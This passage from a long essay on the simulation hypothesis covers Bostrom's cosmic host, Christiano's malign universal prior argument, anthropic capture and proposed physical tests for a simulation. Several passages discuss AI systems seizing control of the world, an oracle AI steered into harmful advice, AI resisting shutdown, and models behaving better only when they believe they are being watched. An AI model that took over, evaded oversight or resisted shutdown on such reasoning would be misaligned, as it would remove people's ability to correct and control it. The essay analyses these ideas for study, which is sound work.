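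The assumption about motivation may be wrong because advanced civilisations might not want to influence anybody. They could hide for fear of being attacked, stay at home because expansion takes too many resources, or be indifferent. The assumption about convergence is also uncertain. Human reasoning may depend heavily on our peculiar evolution, and AIs built by very different species might not come to agree. Messages between distant civilisations could take millions of years, which makes it hard to negotiate a rule or check that anyone follows it. In a small accompanying test with 30 invented moral dilemmas, instructions that assumed a 90% credence in such norms made one Gemini language model choose the host's side 17 percentage points more often, but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6.

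Some of these doubts matter less for simulators than for distant civilisations, because simulators have chosen to create something and can observe the people they simulate without waiting for signals. But the critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm survives because several parties expect one another to follow it, while a dominant party can impose a rule with almost no effort and drop it whenever it likes. Simulators have that kind of power over simulated people. Norms among simulators might restrain them, but simulated people have no offers or threats that could.

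Bostrom is tentative about convergence and describes a range of possible hosts, from a single being to many members working against one another. His boldest guesses are about superintelligence. A superintelligent AI could work out what the host's norms require much better than we can, and would have far more power to act on them. He therefore suggests that the host may want us to build one, if it would be cooperative, and may dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never do.

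It is less clear what kind of AI the host would prefer. Bostrom thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy. We would much rather have one galaxy to use for certain than a 1% chance of 100. An AI with human values might therefore be a better neighbour than one that always wanted more. But if nearly all AIs that escape their makers' control end up with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might welcome another of them.

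The host's wish for a superintelligence would conflict with simulators' wish to save computing power. Simulators who wanted to save computing power would have a reason to end our history before we built powerful computers, while those who wanted a new member of the host would have a reason to let it continue. Bostrom notes that a delay in building superintelligence may reduce the computing power simulators use if they plan to run our world until a fixed year, but may increase it if they plan to run our world until we succeed.

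### Reward and punishment

In his original 2003 paper, Bostrom gave a reason why civilisations at every level might behave well without communicating with each other. If nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everybody has to consider that simulators might be watching and might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds or in an afterlife. Even an unsimulated civilisation would have this reason to behave ethically. And if simulators have a reason to be ethical, the people they simulate have more reason to expect moral judgement and so to be good themselves, which Bostrom called a virtuous circle.

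A norm that protects simulated people could emerge. A civilisation that wants its simulators to treat it kindly might hope to earn this by being kind to the people it simulates. Unlike an agreement between galaxies, such a norm needs no messages or enforcement between equals. Each civilisation only has to think that it may have simulators who care how it treats the people it simulates.

But this circular argument needs some initial reason to expect simulators to reward kindness. If they were interested only in the causes of wars, they would have no reason to reward it, and a simulated person who knew this would have no selfish reason to be kind. The argument works only if simulators are more likely to reward good conduct than bad, and judge it by a standard similar to ours. This selfish reason is also weaker for people who are confident that they live in base reality. If Greene is right that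 we should believe we do, we have less reason to fear termination or judgement.

Like Bostrom, Greene considers whether simulators who ended our world might give us an afterlife, or even feel morally obliged to. If we had good grounds to expect this, termination would be less of a disaster. He thinks the idea resembles "speculative theology" for now, because people's moral beliefs already differ so much that we can't predict what posthumans will believe.

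People suffer a lot in our world, so if we have simulators, they probably either don't follow a norm of kindness towards the people they simulate or think that a later life will make up for this one. A person who hopes for a reward from them has to count on the second possibility.

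## Simulators who want to influence the agents they simulate

In Elga's story, the Philosophy Defense Force creates a duplicate of Dr. Evil only to change what he does. Simulators could similarly influence a decision-maker, even one in a universe they can never reach, by simulating it many times and controlling what happens to the copies. This works only if the original can't tell itself from the copies and takes seriously that it may be one of them. An agent that makes important decisions might therefore have a special reason to expect simulators to try to influence it this way, whatever their ultimate goals.

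The most detailed version of the argument concerns an idealised reasoner that takes its starting credences from the universal prior.

### How the universal prior assigns weight

The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, treats an agent's observations, such as a camera recording, as a string of zeros and ones. Every computer program whose output begins with that string counts as a hypothesis about where the observations came from. A program L bits long has a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The string's probability is the total weight of all these programs.

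Suppose a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program have both correctly printed everything the agent has seen so far. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one because it is ten bits shorter. If the shorter program prints 0 next, the longer one prints 1, and no other program matters, the agent should give a probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.1%, to seeing a 1. If a 1 appears, the agent rules out the shorter program and relies on the longer one.

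This is a precise version of the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that if some program generates the observations without randomness, the number of wrong predictions can't exceed a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes two well-known problems with the Solomonoff prior: nobody can compute it, and the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length, because an interpreter lets any program for one machine run on another. But a 100-bit interpreter can change a program's weight by a factor of 2^100. Priors based on different machines do converge as data accumulate.

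The prior also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it simulates a universe for trillions of years before printing anything. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates why this matters with an invented programming language in which programmers must type almost every character ten times, but text in quotation marks only once. The shortest way to write most programs is therefore to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add a command that runs it. Similarly, the shortest program that prints your observations might describe a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate you.

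### Christiano's argument

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants of such universes could exploit the universal prior. He starts from the claim that very short programs can describe universes with intelligent inhabitants. Xu illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. In some programming languages, the rules take only six bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern of eight by eight cells, which takes eight bytes, could eventually produce intelligent life, and that two more bytes could specify which cell to read as the program's output. Xu's guess for the whole program is therefore about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

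Christiano supposes that some of these inhabitants would care about other universes. If they found that their own physics was extremely simple, they would realise that the universal prior gives their universe a lot of weight, and that their actions therefore affect the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. They would look for places where someone uses it to make important decisions, such as, in Xu's example, which program to write and run next. By influencing that decision, they could get people in another universe to build a machine that served their values, or even one that recreated them.

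To influence a decision-maker, the simulators would work out what it observes and make their universe's output match those observations exactly. The decision-maker couldn't distinguish their program from one whose output wasn't manipulated. At the moment of decision, the simulators would make the output a false prediction that led to the choice they wanted. The decision-maker might soon discover the error, but it would already have acted. The limit on the number of wrong predictions offers little protection, because one at the right moment may be enough.

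Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it contains no instruction to cheat. The program only describes a simple universe, and the inhabitants come up with the plan on their own.

The last step compares the lengths of the two programs. The straightforward program describes our universe and then picks out one stream of data in it, such as a camera's recording. The rival program describes the simulators' universe, and the simulators choose which streams to imitate. If they divide their efforts equally among 1,000 streams, each stream gets a thousandth of the program's weight, which has the same effect as making the program about ten bits longer. But they can ignore every stream that nobody uses for an important decision. The straightforward program can't narrow the options this way, so it has to pick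 out the camera's recording from everything else in the universe.

In an example with invented numbers, the straightforward program is 800 bits long. The simulators, who ignore everything unimportant, can select the same camera with 650 bits. Specifying their own universe and its output rule takes another 128 bits, so their program is 778 bits long. Because it is 22 bits shorter, it has about 4 million times the weight, and the decision-maker should be almost certain that the recording is about to diverge. If selecting the camera took the simulators 690 bits, their program would be 18 bits longer than the straightforward one and would have less than 1/250,000 of its weight.

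### Whether the saving is real

Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given group of simulators, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. The simulators save 30 to 40 bits by ignoring the rest. Describing their universe alone takes 128 bits, so they would have to save about another 90 elsewhere. They might, because the straightforward program needs bits to locate a sensor, and almost every place in a universe, such as the inside of a star, has none. But nobody knows how many bits it takes to locate one.

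The simulators also have to guess which part of their universe serves as the output, because they can't find out by experiment. Suppose the program has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a zero, write a one or do nothing. That allows 3^80, or more than 10^38, possible rules, and the simulators would see the same world under all of them. Many simple rules would also be useless to them. For example, a rule that reads one cell of the Game of Life from the start produces a great deal of output before anyone exists to control it.

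Christiano replies that the straightforward program has the same difficulty, since a simple rule for reading data from our universe is very unlikely to pick out a particular camera on a particular date. The simulators can succeed without controlling every possible output, as long as their message is more likely to be read than the camera's data. They could write the same message in many conspicuous places, such as the most energetic collisions in their universe or the arrangement of huge clumps of matter. This seems a good reply if the rule is likely to pick out something conspicuous. If the rule is equally likely to read any location, the simulators' advantage depends only on how many places they control.

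Different simulators would also want different things, so their influence might cancel out, as in the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Xu thinks this is less likely under the universal prior, because a universe's weight falls steeply as its description gets longer. If one universe takes 128 bits to describe and the next simplest takes 138, the first has about 1,000 times the influence. Even 100 equally simple groups needn't compete, because each could try to exert influence with a probability of 1% and otherwise leave it to the others. For each group, this reduces its weight by only as much as adding about seven bits to its description would.

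On this argument, shorter programs get so much more weight that the universe with the shortest program could determine the prediction. This makes the simulators' goals harder for us to infer, because we have no way of finding that program or knowing what its universe's inhabitants value.

Wei Dai, in a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suggests a version of the argument that doesn't require the simulators to live in a simpler universe. In his version, the decision-maker lives in Predictoria and the simulators live in Adversaria, which has the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. A program that picks out a decision-maker in either world must specify the laws, the starting conditions and the decision-maker's location, so the programs should be about equally long. But if Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, a trillion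 programs of about that length pick out simulated decision-makers and only one picks out the original.

This is close to Bostrom's argument from the number of observers, and it needs a similar assumption, that civilisations like Predictoria fairly often become civilisations like Adversaria. If important moments keep passing without interference, Predictoria should also become less confident that simulators are waiting to interfere. Dai answers that the simulators could keep starting new simulations from untouched copies of Predictoria, so a long uneventful history would be no reassurance.

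### The problem that nobody can use the prior

Computing the universal prior exactly requires knowing, for every possible program, whether it will ever print your observations. No general method can determine this, since a program that has printed nothing for a million years might still print something tomorrow. The inhabitants of a universe that a program describes therefore can't use the exact prior, or simulate anyone who does.

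*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* turns this into a dilemma. If the universes that the simulators want to influence allow uncomputable processes, the simulators can't simulate them to find out which decisions to influence. If those universes don't allow such processes, the decision-makers there must be using some practical approximation of the universal prior, and Christiano's argument doesn't show that the simulators can influence it. People who want answers in a reasonable time will favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it reaches the relevant data is extremely slow.

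Self-reference adds to the problem. The simulators would need to simulate a world containing a computer that runs programs, including one that describes the simulators' own universe. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it. By the time the simulators saw which of their actions the computer reads, they would have taken that action long ago.

A reader of the essay replies that influence doesn't require an exact simulation, because approximate knowledge can be enough. If a government consults ten experts, for example, one of them can guess which signs of competence the officials look for and use them to win their trust. The essay answers that in a self-referential system even a tiny approximation can change the result completely, so we can't ignore it.

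The preference for fast programs is the more serious objection, but it counts against the straightforward program too. A reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that limits on running time would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. A practical predictor would then rely on an efficient shortcut, and we can't tell from Christiano's argument whether that shortcut would have goals of its own.

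### Whether the reasoner makes a mistake

If the universal prior gives these simulators a lot of weight, that weight may be correct. If most agents with your observations are in simulations whose operators are about to interfere, you should expect interference. It would be odd to call this an attack on your reasoning, since you would be assigning the simulators their true probability.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* starts from this view and then partly abandons it. The universal prior should be trustworthy only if it takes account of everything the reasoner knows, but it leaves out the fact that anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it. Before any data arrive, the prior allows for their source to be a random cloud of dust as well as a sensor attached to a robot. Under this prior, it is therefore surprising that the data come from a decision-maker's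 sensor. Adversaria explains this, because simulators who want to influence decisions would imitate only the data of decision-makers.

Suppose the straightforward program uses 60 bits to specify that the data come from a decision-maker, while the program for Adversaria uses 40 bits to describe Adversaria and needs no more to specify the decision-maker. If the two are otherwise the same length, the program for Adversaria is 20 bits shorter and has about a million times the weight. A reasoner who took for granted that she was a decision-maker wouldn't count the straightforward program's 60 bits. For her, the program for Adversaria would be 40 bits longer than the straightforward one and about a trillion times less probable.

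The essay compares the mistake to roughly this argument for God: it is surprising that I am a thinking being and not a rock, so a thinking being who takes an interest in me probably made the world. Someone who finds it natural that only thinking beings ask why they are not rocks would not be surprised to be a thinking being, and so would not need a creator to explain it.

This diagnosis seems right, and it limits what we can learn about simulators from the argument. The argument gives a reason to expect simulators with this aim only to a reasoner that forgets it is part of the world. For everyone else, the question is again how many simulators have the aim and how many observers with the same evidence they create. The essay still raises many doubts, since Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life quickly, have enormous computing power and care a great deal about universes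 it can't visit. It tentatively concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### Anthropic capture

Simulators could also have this kind of influence without the universal prior. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes *anthropic capture*, in which a machine that thinks it may well be in a simulation behaves in the way it expects its simulators to reward. Habdank writes in *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) that Bostrom has in mind a machine with modest goals that are easy to satisfy.

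Simulators can more easily influence a machine if its wants are modest. Suppose a machine could seize control of the world. If it is not simulated, seizing control gets it everything it wants, while cooperating with people gets it 90% of that. If it is simulated, the simulators give it everything it wants for cooperating and nothing for seizing control. The machine should then cooperate if it thinks the probability that it is simulated is above 1/11, or about 9%. Now suppose the machine always wants more, and control of an unsimulated universe is worth a billion times as much to it as anything it could get by cooperating. It should then seize control unless it is almost certain that it is simulated.

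*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* argues that Christiano's argument is a form of anthropic capture. It imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the oracle whether, in ten years, humanity's president will approve of having gone to war or of having accepted the aliens' demands. Ordinary reasoning favours war, because humanity would almost certainly win and the demands are unjust.

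But the oracle reasons that short simulations containing only itself would take little computing power, and that there may be millions of them for every real decision of this kind. It thinks the most likely reason to run them is to influence oracles in base reality. Values like the aliens' seem more common among civilisations than human values, so the oracle infers that the simulators probably hold them too and will show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval. It makes this prediction without lying and without any preference for the aliens.

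One cause of the disaster is that the oracle and the people it advises have different evidence about whether they are simulated. A farmer on the border who loses his home to the aliens can object that nobody who wanted to influence an oracle would simulate a poor farmer in detail. He is right to think it unlikely that such simulators created him, because they create almost no observers like him. The oracle can accept this and still think that it is probably simulated and that the farmer doesn't exist.

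The other cause is that people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each unsimulated one, but a decision in base reality affects a billion times as many lives as one in a simulation. The unsimulated case then matters 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together. An adviser that cared about results would recommend war, even while predicting that it would probably see a disapproving president. The same comparison makes Tomasik's ratio favour the far future, and it fails if simulated people can receive equally large rewards.

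*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* reintroduces the universal prior only for an infinite universe, where simple counts of observers are undefined. The prior can give more weight to moments that a short program can pick out. Simulators could then run a single copy in a place that is very easy to describe, rather than millions of copies. The essay describes such weights as strange, and mentions a friend who thought that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, because it made us easier to pick out.

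An agent might also protect herself by refusing to cooperate. Simulators who can predict that she will ignore their rewards and threats gain nothing by simulating her, so an agent who ignores them is less likely to be in one of their simulations. Margaret's refusal to run her program was good news for a similar reason. A critic objects that an agent can't simply decide to disregard her beliefs about the world, since she needs them to make any choice. Refusing seems workable for an agent with goals, who can commit herself in advance, but an oracle that only makes predictions can't do this.

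All of these agents could want to know what most simulators would reward. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* suggests that possible simulators share at least one interest, in having us hand power to a machine that estimates their various values and serves them. Handing over power goes well beyond the good manners that Bostrom guesses the cosmic host would expect of us.

Some people have proposed keeping an AI in artificial worlds until it can no longer be sure that it has left them. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects this proposal, predicting that a smart AI would recognise the real world with great confidence because programmers' artificial worlds look so different. The AI might worry a little that more advanced beings are simulating the whole universe, but the programmers' efforts would add little to that worry.

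### Simulation Theology

Habdank instead proposes teaching AI systems a belief about the whole universe, which he calls Simulation Theology. One motive is evidence that AI models behave better when they think someone is testing them. An AI that believed it was always being watched would never expect to misbehave unseen. But as Hanson's advice shows, believing in simulators doesn't by itself make anyone considerate, because the behavior simulators reward depends on what they want. Habdank therefore specifies a goal for the simulators.

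Simulation Theology uses an analogy with robotics. Engineers train robots by running thousands of virtual ones in a simulated world, pooling their experience to improve one control program, and installing that program in a real robot. In Simulation Theology, humans are the virtual robots, and a "Higher-Level Optimizer" in base reality uses our lives to train a network that it will later use there. In this account, AI inside the simulation is a by-product that contributes nothing to the training and ceases to exist when the simulation stops.

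Given this goal, the AI should not kill people, because that removes training data. It should not coerce or manipulate them either, because that corrupts the data by making their choices no longer their own. Nor should it make everyone live the same pleasant life, which would produce data with little new in it. The AI also can't know exactly what the optimizer is looking for, so it must never claim to act on the optimizer's behalf, and it should ignore anyone else who does.

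Habdank expresses the deterrent as a formula. Let p be the AI's credence in Simulation Theology, q the probability that a harmful plan would lead the optimizer to intervene or end the simulation, L the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. The plan is irrational if

pqL > G

If p is 0.01 and q is 0.1, L has to be more than 1,000 times G. Habdank argues that L is large for any AI that values its own survival or humanity's. L is the value of the whole simulation continuing, and people can switch off the AI without ending the simulation, so the formula gives the AI no reason to resist being switched off.

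The difficulty is p, the AI's credence in this proposal. Habdank says that he chose the tenets for their effect on behaviour, and that robot training is an analogy, not evidence that we live in such a simulation. He also requires the designers to tell the AI this, so that its credence can match the evidence. An AI that has read the other proposals about simulators' goals may then find this one very unlikely. The formula also leaves out simulators who reward the opposite conduct, whom the AI would have to consider. For example, simulators trying to forecast what kinds of AI escape human control might lose interest in a world whose AIs were all cautious.

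Habdank recognises that the deterrent is only as strong as the AI's belief, and would rather the AI came to care about human flourishing for its own sake, with fear as a fallback. He also warns that the belief could do harm if an AI decided that suffering makes good training data, or resisted being switched off because it thought its work served the optimizer. He answers the first concern by arguing that the harm is obvious to the AI, while the training value of suffering is unknowable.

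To test this, Habdank would train several versions of one model that differ only in what they learn. One would learn the full worldview. Others would learn only that someone is always watching, only that they could be shut down, or only that human flourishing matters. Another would learn an equally elaborate story about the universe with no moral content, and another would learn the same rules of conduct without a story. If the plain rules worked as well as the full worldview, he would prefer the rules. The paper reports no results, because nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology. Even successful experiments would not show whether the optimizer exists, because they measure only how the belief affects the model's behaviour.

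## Observations and experiments that could reveal a simulation

We could get evidence that we are simulated if the simulators told us, if we learned something about civilisations that changed the probability of Bostrom's other two claims, or if we found traces of the program in our physics. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on how much more probable the observation is if we are simulated than if we are not.

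### Messages from the simulators

Bostrom's pop-up window would be convincing only if nothing else could easily produce it. If it appeared on your laptop, a prank would be a much better explanation. If it hung over every city for a week and cameras recorded it, pranks and hallucinations could hardly explain it, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a simulation would be enormous. Bostrom adds that simulators could lift us into their own level of reality. That would show that our old world was a simulation, though the new one might be simulated too.

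The physicists Hsu and Zee, in *Message in the Sky*, ask how a creator could tell every advanced civilisation that someone made the universe on purpose. They choose the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, because any technological civilisation can observe it. They reject the human genome and the rocks of the Grand Canyon, which other civilisations don't have. The radiation's temperature varies by about one part in 100,000 across the sky, and astronomers measure how strong the variations are at each angular size.

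Hsu and Zee propose that a creator could leave a message in the temperature variations of the cosmic microwave background. At each angular size, the strength of the variations could be above, below or equal to what physics predicts, which gives the creator three symbols. Hsu and Zee suggest using them to describe the mathematical symmetries behind the fundamental forces. The creator would only have to adjust the universe's laws or starting conditions, and wouldn't need to intervene later. Hsu and Zee estimate that the message could contain up to 100,000 bits.

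In *The Real Message in the Sky*, Scott and Zibin reduce this to about 300 bits, because variations of similar sizes blur together and a creator couldn't set each one separately. They also point out that the exact pattern depends on where and when someone observes it, so only particular observers at a particular time could read a long message. Hsu and Zee reply that 300 bits would still be enough for the message they have in mind.

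Hippke (2020), in *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background*, used data from the Planck and WMAP satellites. He subtracted the standard cosmological model from the measurements and wrote a 1 wherever the result was positive and a 0 wherever it was negative. He estimated that the spectrum could hold about 1,000 bits. The data from the two satellites agreed on 409 of the first 500. He put the average probability that a bit is correct at about 90% where they agree and 60% where they don't.

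He compared the bits with the binary digits of π, e, the golden ratio and the square root of 2, and searched an online encyclopedia of number sequences for parts of the message. He found nothing convincing. The first 500 bits contain 254 of one digit and 246 of the other, and they pass standard tests for randomness. He concluded that there is no obvious message.

The search could have missed a message because, on Hippke's figures, about 15% of the bits are wrong. Even if the sky contained the first 30 binary digits of π, the chance of reading all 30 correctly would be less than 1%. A short match would mean little, since any particular run of ten binary digits has almost a 40% chance of appearing somewhere in 500 random ones.

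A clear message would show that somebody made our universe deliberately, but not that it runs on a computer. Hsu and Zee imagine a school pupil who creates our universe as a science experiment. The pupil could have left the same message whether the universe was physical or simulated.

The message would also reveal little about the creator's goals, since a list of symmetries only describes physics. But its existence would be strong evidence against simulators who need us to be unaware of them, such as historians who want a faithful rerun. If only people near Earth in our era could read it, the creator would probably be interested in us, whereas a message to every civilisation would suggest no such interest.

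### Evidence about civilisations

Even if simulators never contact us, we could learn something about Bostrom's first two claims, that almost no civilisations mature and that almost no mature ones run many ancestor-simulations. If we discovered dangers that practically every advanced civilisation succumbs to, the first claim would become more probable and the third, that almost all people like us are simulated, less probable. In the earlier example, coming close to maturity with no danger in sight raised credence in the third claim from 1/3 to 2/5.

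Reaching technological maturity could be evidence against our being simulated, because simulators may end their simulations before then to save computing power. Suppose you give a credence of one third to each of three claims: nearly all civilisations perish before maturity, those that survive don't run simulations, or nearly everyone is simulated. Suppose also that the probability of reaching maturity is 0.01 under the first claim, practically 1 under the second, and about 0.01 under the third, because simulators let only one history in a hundred continue that far. If we then reached maturity, your credence in the third claim would fall to about 0.01, and your credence in the second would rise to 0.98.

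Evidence about what people want is weaker. Many people enjoy historical games, but we would expect this even if the second claim is true. That claim is about mature civilisations, which may have lost the wish to run ancestor-simulations or banned them. A worldwide ban that nobody could evade would be better evidence for it, but still evidence from only one civilisation.

Bostrom doubts that any simple experiment could soon settle which of the three claims is true. He points out that most theoretical science cannot be tested that way either.

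### What creating simulated people would show

The most disputed evidence of this kind would be our own success in creating conscious simulated people. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom treats it as strong evidence against his first two claims, and so for the third. Kipping agrees. His estimate of just under one half starts from even odds that nobody ever runs such simulations, and running some ourselves would rule that possibility out. He calculates that the probability of being in base reality would then be

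λ / N

where λ is the number of simulations that each simulating civilisation runs directly and N is the total number of simulated realities. If there are many levels of simulation, N is far larger than λ, and we are almost certainly simulated.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* points out that in a simulated world, an attempt to run a simulation can fail because the computers outside that world aren't powerful enough to support it, which can't happen in base reality. Success would therefore be evidence against being in a simulation that prevents further ones, and evidence for being in one that allows them. Without a reason to favour either kind, the article considers the evidence equivocal. But because simulators have reason to prevent nested simulations for their own safety, it leans towards treating success as evidence that we are not simulated.

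Thomas also argues that success would not necessarily make the simulation hypothesis more probable. In his example, one world is in base reality, 100 are on the first simulated level and 10,000 are on the second. Only 101 of these 10,101 worlds contain simulations, and 100 of those 101 are themselves simulated.

Suppose you think reality is equally likely to be a single world without simulations or an unsimulated world running 100 simulated worlds, which together run 10,000 more. Suppose also that all the worlds have equal populations. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a narrow reference class, your credence in being simulated is just under 0.5. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it is about 0.9998. If your civilisation then runs its first simulations, you can rule out being in the single world or in any of the 10,000 worlds at the bottom, since none of them runs simulations.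 Your credence becomes 100/101, or about 0.99, under both assumptions, so the event is strong evidence for the simulation hypothesis under SSA but evidence against it under SIA.

Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. In this example, anyone who has just run a simulation should be nearly certain that she is simulated, whether doing so raised or lowered her credence. But if simulators in base reality created 10,000 worlds and prevented all of them from running simulations, running one would prove that she was in base reality. Her credence after running a simulation should depend on how many simulated worlds run simulations for each unsimulated world that does.

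We would also have to know that the people we had created were conscious, and *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* says it is unclear how we could know this. If they weren't, we would have built only a very detailed model, and we still wouldn't know whether anyone can create conscious simulated people.

### A grid in space

Physicists already simulate regions of space a few times the width of a proton to study the force that holds atomic nuclei together. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) ask what we would notice if someone had simulated our universe on a cubic grid in the same way.

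In continuous space, all directions are alike. A cubic grid, like a chessboard, looks the same after a quarter turn but not after a turn of 20 degrees. This difference between directions barely affects a particle whose wavelength is much longer than the spacing between grid points. A particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, and its energy depends on its direction of travel.

In the formula that Beane and colleagues use for particles such as photons, a particle moving along one of the grid's axes has slightly less energy than one with the same momentum moving along the long diagonal of the cube. For a massless particle, the relative difference is about

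(bk)² / 36

where b is the spacing and k is the momentum, in units where bk is a pure number. If bk is 0.1, the difference is about 0.03%. With a tenth of the momentum, it is a hundred times smaller. The best place to look is therefore among the most energetic particles we can observe.

Cosmic rays are mostly protons and other atomic nuclei that reach the Earth from space. A single one can have as much energy as a thrown tennis ball. Above a certain energy, protons should lose energy by colliding with the microwave background, so very few should reach us from far away. Beane and colleagues put this limit at about 6 × 10^20 electronvolts, though the more usual figure is 5 × 10^19. Observers see the number of cosmic rays fall steeply at around these energies.

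A simulation that ran on a grid of points in space would limit how much energy a particle can have, and wider spacing would lower the limit. Since we observe cosmic rays with energies near 10^20 electronvolts, Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing can't be more than about 10^-27 metres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the spacing were close to this, the grid could be causing the observed drop in the number of cosmic rays at the highest energies, and the directions those rays arrive from would have the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing were much smaller, collisions with the cosmic microwave background would remove the particles energetic enough to reveal the grid.

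"Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation" also derives limits on the grid's spacing from precise laboratory measurements, though these are weaker than the cosmic-ray limit. For example, a grid could slightly change the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 2012, the measured value differed from the theoretical prediction, and a grid with a spacing a few thousand times larger than the cosmic-ray limit would have accounted for the difference. Physicists revised the prediction in 2025, which removed most of the discrepancy.

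An uneven distribution of cosmic rays wouldn't be enough to show that we are simulated, because their sources may be unevenly distributed too. A cubic pattern in the distribution would be much harder to explain that way. But it would be evidence for a grid, and space might naturally have a grid-like structure. Suppose the pattern has a probability of one in 10,000 if we are simulated and one in 100,000 if we are not. Finding it would then give a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise a credence of 0.2 in being simulated to about 0.71, which still leaves room for doubt.

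A simulation probably wouldn't show the pattern, because simulators could easily avoid it. Beane and colleagues assume an early simulation that uses the method requiring the least computing, and concede that physicists already have methods that remove much of the distortion. A better method wouldn't remove the limit on energy, but the simulators could raise that limit by using a finer grid. Bostrom objects that a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be very wasteful. With a spacing of 10^-27 metres, it would have more than 10^161 points. Even one operation at each point would take vastly more computing than simulating all of human mental history, which would need at most roughly 10^37 operations.

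Simulators who were interested in people would have little reason to devote computing power to this. Beane and colleagues suggest that simulators might instead want to find out what kinds of universe different laws of physics produce, since string theory may allow around 10^500 versions of those laws. The test would therefore mainly detect simulators who study physics, so a cubic pattern would be evidence about their goals as well as their existence.

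### Detail that appears only when observed

Video games save computing power by displaying only what a player can see. In *On testing the simulation theory* (2017), Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues propose that our world works the same way. They predict that the result of a quantum experiment depends on what information is available to an observer, not on what a machine has detected.

Campbell and colleagues base their tests on the double-slit experiment. If physicists send photons one at a time through two slits without registering which slit each one goes through, the photons gradually build up a striped interference pattern on a screen. The stripes disappear if a detector registers the slit. Campbell and colleagues propose leaving the detector on but disconnecting whatever records its data. They expect the stripes to return, because no observer could find out which slit any photon used.

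In another version, the experimenters save the screen data on one flash drive and the slit data on another, and repeat this many times. Before looking at any of the data, they pick half of the slit drives at random and destroy them beyond recovery. The test succeeds if stripes appear only on the screen drives whose matching slit drives were destroyed. Campbell and colleagues count data as available if a durable record exists, even if nobody has read it.

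Standard quantum mechanics predicts instead that unplugging a cable or destroying a flash drive afterwards should make no difference. *Bohr's complementarity* (2026) explains that interference is lost as soon as a detector carries information about the path, even if the information is only potentially available. Experiments already support this. Large molecules lose their interference pattern when they collide with stray gas, even though nobody records where the gas goes.

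Campbell and colleagues rely partly on the *delayed-choice quantum eraser*, an experiment that can seem to show that erasing information brings the stripes back. A crystal produces pairs of linked photons. One photon of each pair hits a screen, and its partner later reaches one of four detectors. Two of the detectors reveal which path the photon took, and the other two erase that information. If the experimenters select only the screen hits whose partners reached one particular erasing detector, they see stripes.

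But each of the two erasing detectors corresponds to a different set of stripes, and the bright bands of one set fill the dark bands of the other, so together they make a pattern without stripes. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) stresses that the complete pattern on the screen is two clumps whether or not the path information is erased. Physics World's *The quantum eraser doesn't rewrite the past* compares the detector results to 3D glasses, which separate two images that were on the screen all along.

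This creates a problem for another of the proposed tests, in which a microprocessor uses the place where the first photon lands to predict whether its partner's path information will be erased. Campbell and colleagues calculate that the probability of its being kept should be

1 / (1 + 2cos²(πx/a))

where x is the position on the screen and a is the distance between neighbouring stripes. It is one third at the centre of a bright stripe and 1 at the centre of a dark one. But the formula uses only one set of stripes for all the photons whose path information is erased. With both sets, the probability is one half everywhere, and the microprocessor can do no better than guess.

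Campbell and colleagues make the same mistake in their most elaborate proposal. An experimenter sees where the first photon lands and has about half a minute to decide whether to record its partner's path. The complete pattern can't be striped when she leaves the path unrecorded and clumped when she records it, because she could base her decision on where the photon landed and create a contradiction. They conclude that any possible outcome would be either a sign of a simulation or a paradox. But quantum mechanics predicts one of their supposed signs, a clumped pattern whatever the experimenter does.

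If one result of a test would support a hypothesis, another possible result must count against it. The probabilities of all the possible results add up to 1 whether or not we are simulated. So if some results are more probable in a simulation, others must be less probable, and seeing one of those would be evidence against the simulation hypothesis.

IFLScience's *Controversial physicists say they are about to test whether we're living in a simulation* reports that the team raised money on Kickstarter and that California State Polytechnic University in Pomona and an unnamed Canadian university were involved in the tests. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell*, the programme still described itself as unfinished in April 2026. The encyclopedia also reports a message from David Chartrand, executive director of Campbell's research centre, saying that seven experiments over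 three years at Polytechnique Montréal had falsified one version of the hypothesis.

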